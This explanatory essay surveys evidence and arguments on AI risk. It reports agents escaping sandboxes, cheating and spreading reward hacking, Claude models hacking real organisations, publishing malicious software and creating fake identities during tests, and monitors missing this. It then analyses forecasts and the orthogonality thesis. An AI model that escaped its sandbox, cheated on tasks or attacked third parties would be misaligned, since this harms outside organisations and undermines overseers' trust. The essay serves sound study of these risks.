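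Such figures depend on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something useful outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models had. The reported rate of "escape" would be very different depending on which of these two behaviors it counted. Simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

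The choice of denominator can affect a reported cheating rate as much as the definition of cheating does. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and found that 37.1% of their successes involved cheating. The models succeeded in 41.5% of attempts and succeeded without cheating in 26.1%, so cheating produced a success in about 15% of all attempts. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts and, in an audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in 0.3% of all logs. NIST warned readers to treat its cheating figures as what its current tool had detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

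One of the 22 models never cheated under the ordinary instructions, but it had only 23 chances, so its true rate could easily be several per cent. Stricter instructions reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when Kouremetis told them not to.

Other agents can also affect how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a company tests agents one at a time and then uses hundreds together, its results may therefore not predict how often they cheat.

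### When the targets were real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The tests ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the models' public versions.

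Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and the model could reach it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party after its task had become impossible and it had repeatedly tried to give up.

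In the remaining incident, an internal research model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy. It later corrected this conclusion and stopped. When the researchers replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original run alone would have been misleadingly reassuring.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless because they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. It also found "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempts to hide what they had done, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

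These incidents differ from the blackmail study because nobody designed them to tempt a model into attacking a real organisation. A model that dismisses a staged scenario as fake is right and harms nobody, but Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while attacking real systems. The incidents therefore show that Claude models can cause this kind of harm outside a staged scenario, at least when their safeguards are off and their task is to hack something.

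They also support the warning in *Lessons from a Chimp* about reading too much into a model's behaviour or the model's own account of that behaviour. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

The researchers also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded more to information about permission. It interacted with the real company's system in about 69% of replays, though often only to read data. This fell to about 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero after an explicit message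 from the operator. Such experiments are much better evidence than the original incidents of what a model would do in slightly different circumstances.

In its July report, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs where Claude could have obtained internet access and identified the first three incidents. They comprised six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. But the total covers several models and many kinds of task, and we don't know how many of the runs gave a model a similar opportunity.

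Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to measure the behaviour under conditions closer to the real ones. The table gives the results for four of the eight Claude models it tested. The hacking task had no solution within the permitted area, and the severely harmful acts included deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system. The last scenario was a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

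| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other coding tasks | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 looks worst in the first column, Sonnet 4.6 looks worst in the second, and they look about the same in the last. No single number in the table measures how often a model is dangerous.

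A separate case, from tests in which the UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access, raises more concern about honesty. UK AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5. That is about 21% of Mythos 5's runs, compared with about 1% of the other models' runs combined.

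Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a software project, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore covers only its own four incidents, not everything the model did that summer. The UK researchers were not sure when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026).

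### How far the results carry over

A model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 was more likely to resort to blackmail when it concluded that the situation was real. The pattern was the reverse in Anthropic's simulated hacking task, where the model described at least part of the situation as fake in every run with a severely harmful act. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

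Always adjusting the measured rate in the same direction therefore won't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and researchers can't always tell when a model has this suspicion. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model was often aware of being tested but did not always put this into words. Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, so its 3.1% rate is a less certain guide to how it will behave in actual use.

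The choice of scenarios is another limit. In Anthropic's simulations, an automated tester tried to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would have produced. Anthropic doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in actual use. If they arose in one task in 10,000, the 82% rate would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall chance of a severely harmful act, compared with about 0.8 points if they arose in one task in 100.

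The choice of tests can also make a model look too safe. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested it and rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models. In the later hacking simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, which did so in 39% of runs. The earlier tests had not included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution in the permitted area. Anthropic's rating was a forecast of the model's behaviour based on many tests, and it was wrong about an important case.

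Monitoring a model in use avoids having to guess which situations will come up. In a document covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted acts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single output, and a long task can involve thousands of them, so this figure can't be compared directly with a rate per run. Monitors can also miss unwanted acts. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as causing no real harm.

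*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a report on Gray Swan's results, quotes the view that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse to come when the stakes are higher. This inference needs a further premise, such as that both kinds of behaviour have the same cause. There is some evidence that they can. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. But Mythos 5 was one of those eight, so its 82% in the hacking task did not carry over to this one.

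The largest gap is between these acts and taking power from humanity. The models acquired passwords and access to other people's computers because these were useful for their tasks, as one would expect on a small scale from the instrumental convergence thesis. This is evidence for the milder claim that agents pursue such means, but not for Thorstad's catastrophic version of the thesis.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived people. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. A few incidents came close in severity to what a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running outside human control) would have required. Keeping one going against a serious effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

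That limit will probably weaken as models improve. The absence of goals beyond the assigned task is more reassuring, since greater ability alone would not change it. But it would not reassure someone who expects scheming, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would also stick to its task.

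## The prediction that dangerous systems will be built and deployed

The fourth step of the argument for AI risk is the prediction that companies or governments will build and deploy systems with dangerous goals. Tests of current models can support a forecast of how those models will behave, but this step is also a forecast about people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people.

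| Subject of the premise | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | Forecast |
| 2. Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | Conditional forecast about people |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Conditional claim about engineering |
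| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | Conditional forecast |
| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | Conditional forecast |
| 6. Catastrophe | This will destroy humanity's long-term potential | Conditional claim, partly about values |

All six premises have the same deadline, 2070, and each one after the first is conditional on the earlier ones. The first premise, that building APS systems "will become possible and financially feasible" by 2070, is a dated forecast about technology and money, even though it contains the word "possible". If nobody could afford to build an APS system until 2090, the premise would be false, but the orthogonality thesis could still be true.

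The probability that all six premises are true is a product:

P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The first factor is the only one that isn't conditional on any other. Without it, we could use the other five to estimate how dangerous a world with APS systems would be, but not how likely such a world is.

The prediction that someone will deploy a misaligned system appears only in the word "deployed" in premise 4 of Carlsmith's argument. Premise 2 is about incentives, which people sometimes resist, and premise 3 is about what is hard to build. The argument depends heavily on the prediction of deployment, and Carlsmith defends it separately.

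### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

Carlsmith begins with reasons to think that nobody would build or deploy dangerous systems. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than expect constant crashes. Similarly, if it were hard to stop cleaning robots from killing people's cats, companies would struggle to sell the robots. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

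Carlsmith therefore doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that is obviously useless or out of control. He worries about systems that do well in testing and are extremely useful. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than people, that would design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about being helpful and would seize power if that got them more food. But in a pandemic there would be strong pressure to let them work on a vaccine, and politicians who refused their help would lose elections to politicians who accepted it.

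The number of developers matters too. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 23% with five developers, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. Carlsmith makes this point without the numbers and notes that the safety of different systems may be correlated. If every developer used the same reliable alignment method, 50 developers might be hardly more dangerous than five.

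Developers will test their systems first, but a schemer would behave well in the tests. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which something similar happened without any planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured how fast each mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and deleted those that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, but the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed. The experiment shows that selection can defeat a safety test, but not how often this will happen.

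A system might also gain influence over the real world before anyone decides to release it, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". Some of the 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during tests came close to this, although a configuration error had let the models out of the test environment.

One uncertainty in Carlsmith's premises has shrunk since 2021. He thought companies might mostly want systems that did not plan, since tasks such as translation don't seem to require planning, and he judged that the AI systems of the time lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. This is good evidence that there are strong incentives to build systems that plan, as premise 2 requires, but it is not evidence that those systems will try to take power.

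### Two arguments that start with "if"

Grace summarises the basic case for AI risk in three premises, all of them conditional:

- If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
- If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe.
- If most of those systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

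To turn this into a forecast, one has to add that people will build superhuman AI by some date, and that enough of the systems they build and use will be goal-directed in the dangerous sense. Grace says little about the date but has serious doubts about whether people would choose systems of that kind.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat has a little, while a system with much more might keep a room at the right temperature by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Customers want some initiative from an AI system, but if highly goal-directed systems cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy less goal-directed ones. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. People also rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there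 may not be much demand for AI systems that do. Customers also have a reason to avoid an AI system whose values they can't check, even if those values are fine.

These are reasons to expect less demand for dangerous systems, but not to expect that nobody will build one. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think it was overwhelmingly likely.

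In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make a narrower claim than the title suggests. They write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They do not qualify this with "probably", so their claim is much stronger than any of Grace's three premises.

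A reader could fully accept the conditional claim and still expect humanity to survive. They might think that governments will prevent anyone from building superintelligence, or that nobody will manage it until techniques have changed beyond recognition. A forecast of extinction also needs the premise that someone will build superintelligence before governments prevent it or techniques change that much. If the conditional is certain, the chance of extinction by this route equals the chance that this premise is true.

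Yudkowsky and Soares write that the creation of superintelligence "can yet be prevented", and they hope their book will persuade people to prevent it. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* states that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. *Resources for Part II*, on the same site, states that the extinction story in the middle of the book "isn't a prediction", because the future could go many other ways.

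A Lawfare article about the book mentions two reasons to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Companies could build AI systems that automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones. Both are claims about what is possible, so they aren't enough by themselves to predict that dangerous systems will be built and deployed.

The word "default" does blur the distinction in the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that the "default outcome" is lethal. In a summary of the book, AI Frontiers takes this to mean the default outcome of building superhuman AI, which is still a conditional claim. But readers could easily take it to mean the default outcome of the world's present course. That would be a forecast that someone will build superintelligence unless people act to stop it, and it would need evidence about companies and governments as well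 as AI.

### What people will eventually be able to build

Another, more general argument is that people will build whatever can be built. Bostrom (2009) calls this the "Technological Completion Conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity*. He conjectures that humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research and development continue.

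Without the condition that research continues, the conjecture would apply even if civilisation collapsed next year and all research stopped. Bostrom notes that someone could accept the conjecture and still think that research will stop before humanity gains all these capabilities.

Bostrom's conjecture applies unless development efforts "effectively cease", and this condition concerns research as a whole. If governments banned work on superintelligence but let the rest of science continue, people would still get the forbidden capability, according to the conjecture. Bostrom suggests that they might reach it by an indirect route, or that progress in other fields might make the neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. Under the conjecture, people can therefore delay a particular capability, but they can't prevent it forever while science continues.

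Bostrom's conjecture is bold, and he doesn't present it as certain. He points out that it would be false if an important capability required a technology that people could develop but never did. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example, unless people found another way to get the same capability. The conjecture would also be false if some technology were physically possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort.

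Even if the conjecture is true, it gives little support to Carlsmith's premises. It has no date, so it cannot show that anything will happen by 2070. It also covers only what people will be able to do, and Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. For example, a civilisation might know how to build a paperclip maximiser but never want to build one.

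### Whether dangerous systems would fail early

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a competing forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they expect people to remain in control of it. They call this the median outcome and do not give it a probability.

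Their case against the paperclip scenario rests on how organisations adopt technology. A system would have to prove reliable at less important tasks long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the instruction too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before it could turn the planet into paperclips.

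Narayanan and Kapoor support this with examples of how slowly AI has spread where mistakes can cause serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand testing. A sepsis prediction tool from the healthcare software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition.

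The sepsis tool also shows that early success is not always good evidence of reliability, which weakens the argument. The tool passed its developer's tests and reached hospitals before anyone discovered the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people did discover the fault, and that this is why hospitals are cautious.

Carlsmith would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the over-literal robot. They disagree about a robot that politely fetches the paperclips every time but would behave differently if it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a system's internal workings, using other AI systems to help detect deception, and protecting whatever a deceptive system might attack. These measures may work, but the claim that they will is a forecast about the success of future research, and what happens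 to the over-literal robot doesn't support it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this happened without a formal decision by their institutions. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

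The AI Futures Project responds to the claim about early tests by pointing to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In 2025, after an update that told it to avoid political correctness, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. It was soon back online, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

Grok does not clearly support either side. The company clearly had not made sure that the update was reliable before releasing it to a huge audience. But the fault was obvious, it affected a chatbot rather than a power station, and the company took the chatbot down, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The figures for doctors and lawyers are also less alarming than they look, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still makes the decision.

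By late 2026, the evidence on the speed of adoption was mixed. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses used AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The average business is adopting AI slowly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while the leading industries are well ahead, as the AI Futures Project would expect.

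The idea that unreliable systems fail early has held up less well. Gray Swan found that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated frequently, but this did not keep it off the market, and Anthropic discovered Mythos 5's worst behaviour only after releasing the model. The better results of Mythos 5.2 suggest that developers do respond to such failures. So misbehaviour in ordinary uses seems more likely to improve the next model than to keep the current one out of use.

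Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about decisions with very serious consequences, so none of this refutes it. A company may accept an agent that sometimes cheats at coding and still refuse to let it run a chemical plant. But their argument depends on organisations becoming much stricter as the stakes rise, and the evidence from coding agents can't show that they will.

### Checkpoints

A related argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles, interviews and popular books. They list five checkpoints:

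- whether to build a superintelligence at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of the argument when he says that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. Other proponents note that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for electricity and computer chips, and would want to keep them alive until machines could do all their work. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe them out.

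Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are unpromising, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and hide copies of itself before people tried to shut it down. The first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New abilities can appear in AI models unexpectedly, and developers have commercial reasons to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined in.

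The conclusion of the checkpoints argument is that people can prevent a catastrophe. This possibility claim is probably true, but it does not show that people will prevent one. Much of the reply has the same limitation, because it lists things that a superintelligence "can" or "could" do to get past the later checkpoints.

A forecast requires an estimate of the chance that people will stop at each checkpoint, and some idea of whether failures to stop would tend to occur together. If there were a 50% chance of stopping at each of the five, independently of the others, a dangerous system would get past them all about 3% of the time. But the failures might share a cause, since people who wrongly believed the system was safe would have no reason to stop at any checkpoint. If the failures were linked in this way, the chance of getting past all five could be close to 50%.

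At least one company has now paused briefly by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is better evidence than the failed pause of 2023 that a leading developer will slow down voluntarily, but it is a small step. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

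### From capability to dangerous deployment

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will become powerful enough to pose these risks. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

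The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records.

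The two forecasts define their milestones slightly differently. Beating a 90th-percentile professional is easier than beating the top experts, but "every occupation" is stricter than "virtually all tasks", which allows a few exceptions. The institute also collected its answers in April and May, before AI's rapid progress in the autumn. These differences may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

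Forecasts can vary greatly with the wording of the question. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey in which experts gave a median chance of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the phrasing, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2066. The figure for "full automation of labor" by the same date was 3% or 10%. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 54% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, which had risen to 95% by the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay. But the question was about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they argue a machine could pass without being able to replace a professional.

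A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do. A forecast of dangerous deployment also depends on what people do with them and on what the systems are like:

P(dangerous deployment) = P(capable systems exist) × P(people deploy them | they exist) × P(some are dangerous | people deploy them)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that sufficiently capable systems will exist by 2035, and Ben thinks there is only a 40% chance. Both think there is a 90% chance that people will deploy such systems if they exist. If people do deploy them, Ana thinks there is a 2% chance that some will be dangerous, because she trusts developers to catch the bad ones, and Ben thinks there is a 30% chance. Ana's forecast of dangerous deployment is then about 1.6%, and Ben's is about 11%, even though Ben expects much slower progress.

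Carlsmith disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about the last factor. People try not to deploy systems they know are dangerous, so the systems they deploy should be safer than the ones they could have built. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this selection to work very well. Carlsmith fears it will remove the obviously bad systems and leave the ones that are good at seeming safe.

The delay between building an AI system and using it is shortest inside AI companies. A company that builds a system able to replace its best researchers can put it to work the same day, without launching a product or persuading a cautious customer. For this reason, the AI Futures Project thinks we can learn little about the most important uses of AI from slow adoption by hospitals. Amodei announced that Anthropic will experiment with a checkpoint at this stage, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model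 in research to make AI more capable.

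## Valid and invalid steps from possible to probable

A forecast of dangerous deployment needs evidence about training methods, companies and customers, and the orthogonality thesis contains none. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, published in 2022, Cooper argues that many people treat the thesis as evidence anyway, because they switch between three readings of it:

- It is theoretically possible for almost any motivation to go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
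- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motivation are statistically independent, so an agent's intelligence tells us almost nothing about what it wants.

On the last reading, if only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, and intelligence doesn't make those goals more likely, a superintelligence picked at random would almost certainly be deadly.

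Cooper calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a type of medieval castle. People lived in the bailey, the more comfortable land around the motte, and retreated to the motte, an easily defended mound, when attacked. Here the motte is the claim about theoretical possibility, which people fall back on when challenged. Geraschenko (2016) had similarly complained in a comment on Arbital that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they try to draw conclusions from it.

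The name "orthogonality thesis" can mislead, because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether the two are correlated. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, even though a very tall person can weigh 60 kilograms and a very short person can weigh 110.

Cooper ran two small online polls to find out how common the independence reading is. In one, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have meant only that neither strictly implies the other, which is the possibility reading. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. An early commenter had said that the claim of no statistical relationship was clearly false, which may have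 discouraged people from choosing it.

Cooper guesses that 20–80% of effective altruists who know the thesis believe it asserts independence. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The polls hardly narrow that range. Even if the 16 people had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%, and the other poll points the opposite way.

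A commenter called Steven noticed another problem: neither poll mentioned that people will be trying to build AI with good goals. Someone might think that intelligence and goals are unrelated across all possible programs without expecting programmers to pick a program at random. Steven also doubted that experts often argue from orthogonality alone to the difficulty of alignment. Cooper replied that the essay was about non-experts, who decide where to give money and which careers to recommend. At least one non-expert reader had believed until then that the orthogonality thesis was the main reason researchers were worried.

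### What the cited authors wrote

Cooper's main examples are the papers by Bostrom and Armstrong. Armstrong defends the claim that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". This is a claim about which goals are possible, because a constraint rules things out and "could have" refers to possibility. To Cooper, it sounds as if high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any goal. But possible options need not be equally likely. For example, the rules of chess allow White 20 first moves, and most players choose one of two.

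The rest of the paper also counts against Cooper's reading. Armstrong expects a specific team to build the first AI systems with specific methods, which will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. In a 2012 draft, he predicted that the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AI systems. People could still in theory build an AI with any goal, but the most likely result would be either the goals the designers wanted or some specific error. For the period before then, he defended a "Bayesian" version, the claim that as far as we know now, people could build a superintelligence with more or less any goal if they could build one at all. Despite its name, this version contains no probability, only a claim about what is possible for all we know.

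Cooper has a better objection to Armstrong's choice of which claim to argue against. Armstrong argues mostly against the claim that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, which could be false even if 99% of them turned out to be kind. In the comments on the draft, a reader suggested that self-improvement might require some philosophical ability, which might also lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show this was very unlikely, not impossible, and the reader thought "very unlikely" was too strong. Armstrong's answer is a claim about probability, but it is about whether all superintelligences would converge, not how many would be dangerous.

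Cooper later added three more examples to the essay. One is a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues on the cost-effectiveness of preparing food supplies for global catastrophes. It describes the goals of a superintelligence as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom. Bostrom's thesis supports this if "arbitrary" means that the goals could be anything, but the paper needs another source if it means that they will be unrelated to what the designers want. The citation is therefore at least careless.

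In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a scenario in which an AI designs better and better versions of itself. "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims", he writes. This is a forecast, at least within the scenario. MacAskill associates the scenario with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though Cooper does not remember whether Bostrom makes the claim there. The quoted passage does not mention orthogonality, so it isn't clear that MacAskill inferred his forecast from it. Aims can also differ from humanity's without being catastrophic.

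Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, comes closest to inferring that failure is probable merely because it is possible. If we have no specific reason to expect a sample from an extremely tiny part of an enormous space, he asks, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" This is a counting argument, and it has the weaknesses of other counting arguments about training. But Miles states the extra premise that we have no specific reason to expect success. A critic can dispute that premise by pointing out that developers are aiming at the target, and the disagreement is then about how accurately they can aim.

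The comments on Cooper's essay add a fourth case, a list of points that Yudkowsky sent to the economist Bryan Caplan. From orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, Yudkowsky concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. One commenter objected that alignment could still be easy even if all these points were true. Another replied that Yudkowsky's next sentence begins a separate list of reasons why the problem might be hard, which the first commenter had not seen. Yudkowsky also says that AI "by default" does things we regard as harmful, but this doesn't establish how much effort it will take to prevent that or how much people will make.

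Cooper is therefore right that readers can easily shift from one meaning to another, but the evidence that these authors do so is patchy. Armstrong doesn't, Miles and Yudkowsky add premises, and the other two cases are ambiguous.

### When two possibilities combine

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for AI risk to a short argument:

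1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

In this argument, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction. The first premise combines a cautious forecast ("a realistic prospect") with a conditional claim about what would happen next, and the second premise is a possibility claim.

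Two things can each be possible without being possible together. In logical notation, where ◇A means "possibly A", ◇(A and B) does not follow from ◇A and ◇B. A bridge could be empty at noon tomorrow, and it could be full of lorries then, but it can't be both. Similarly, a superintelligent system may be possible, and so may a system with a murderous goal, since someone could write a weak program with such a goal today. It doesn't follow that a superintelligent system with a murderous goal is possible. Someone who believes that great intelligence always brings good goals can accept the first two claims and deny the third.

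The generality of the orthogonality thesis is meant to close this gap. The order of the words matters, as a commenter on the forum post *orthogonality is expensive* points out. The post takes the thesis to mean that designers can cleanly separate an AI's goals from its core intelligence. The commenter knew it as the claim that for any goal, there exists a possible AI that will try to carry it out. With intelligence levels included, it becomes:

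For almost every *i* and *g*: ◇(there is an agent with intelligence *i* and goal *g*)

Both properties are now inside the same "possibly", so if *i* is superintelligence and *g* is a murderous goal, the formula directly implies that an agent could have both, unless that pair is one of the exceptions that "almost" allows. Geraschenko worries about these exceptions. Defenders of the thesis had told him that circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, do not count as goals. He suspects that other restrictions appear once an agent understands ideas such as symmetry. If these restrictions excluded every dangerous goal, the thesis could be true of nearly all pairs and still give no reason to worry.

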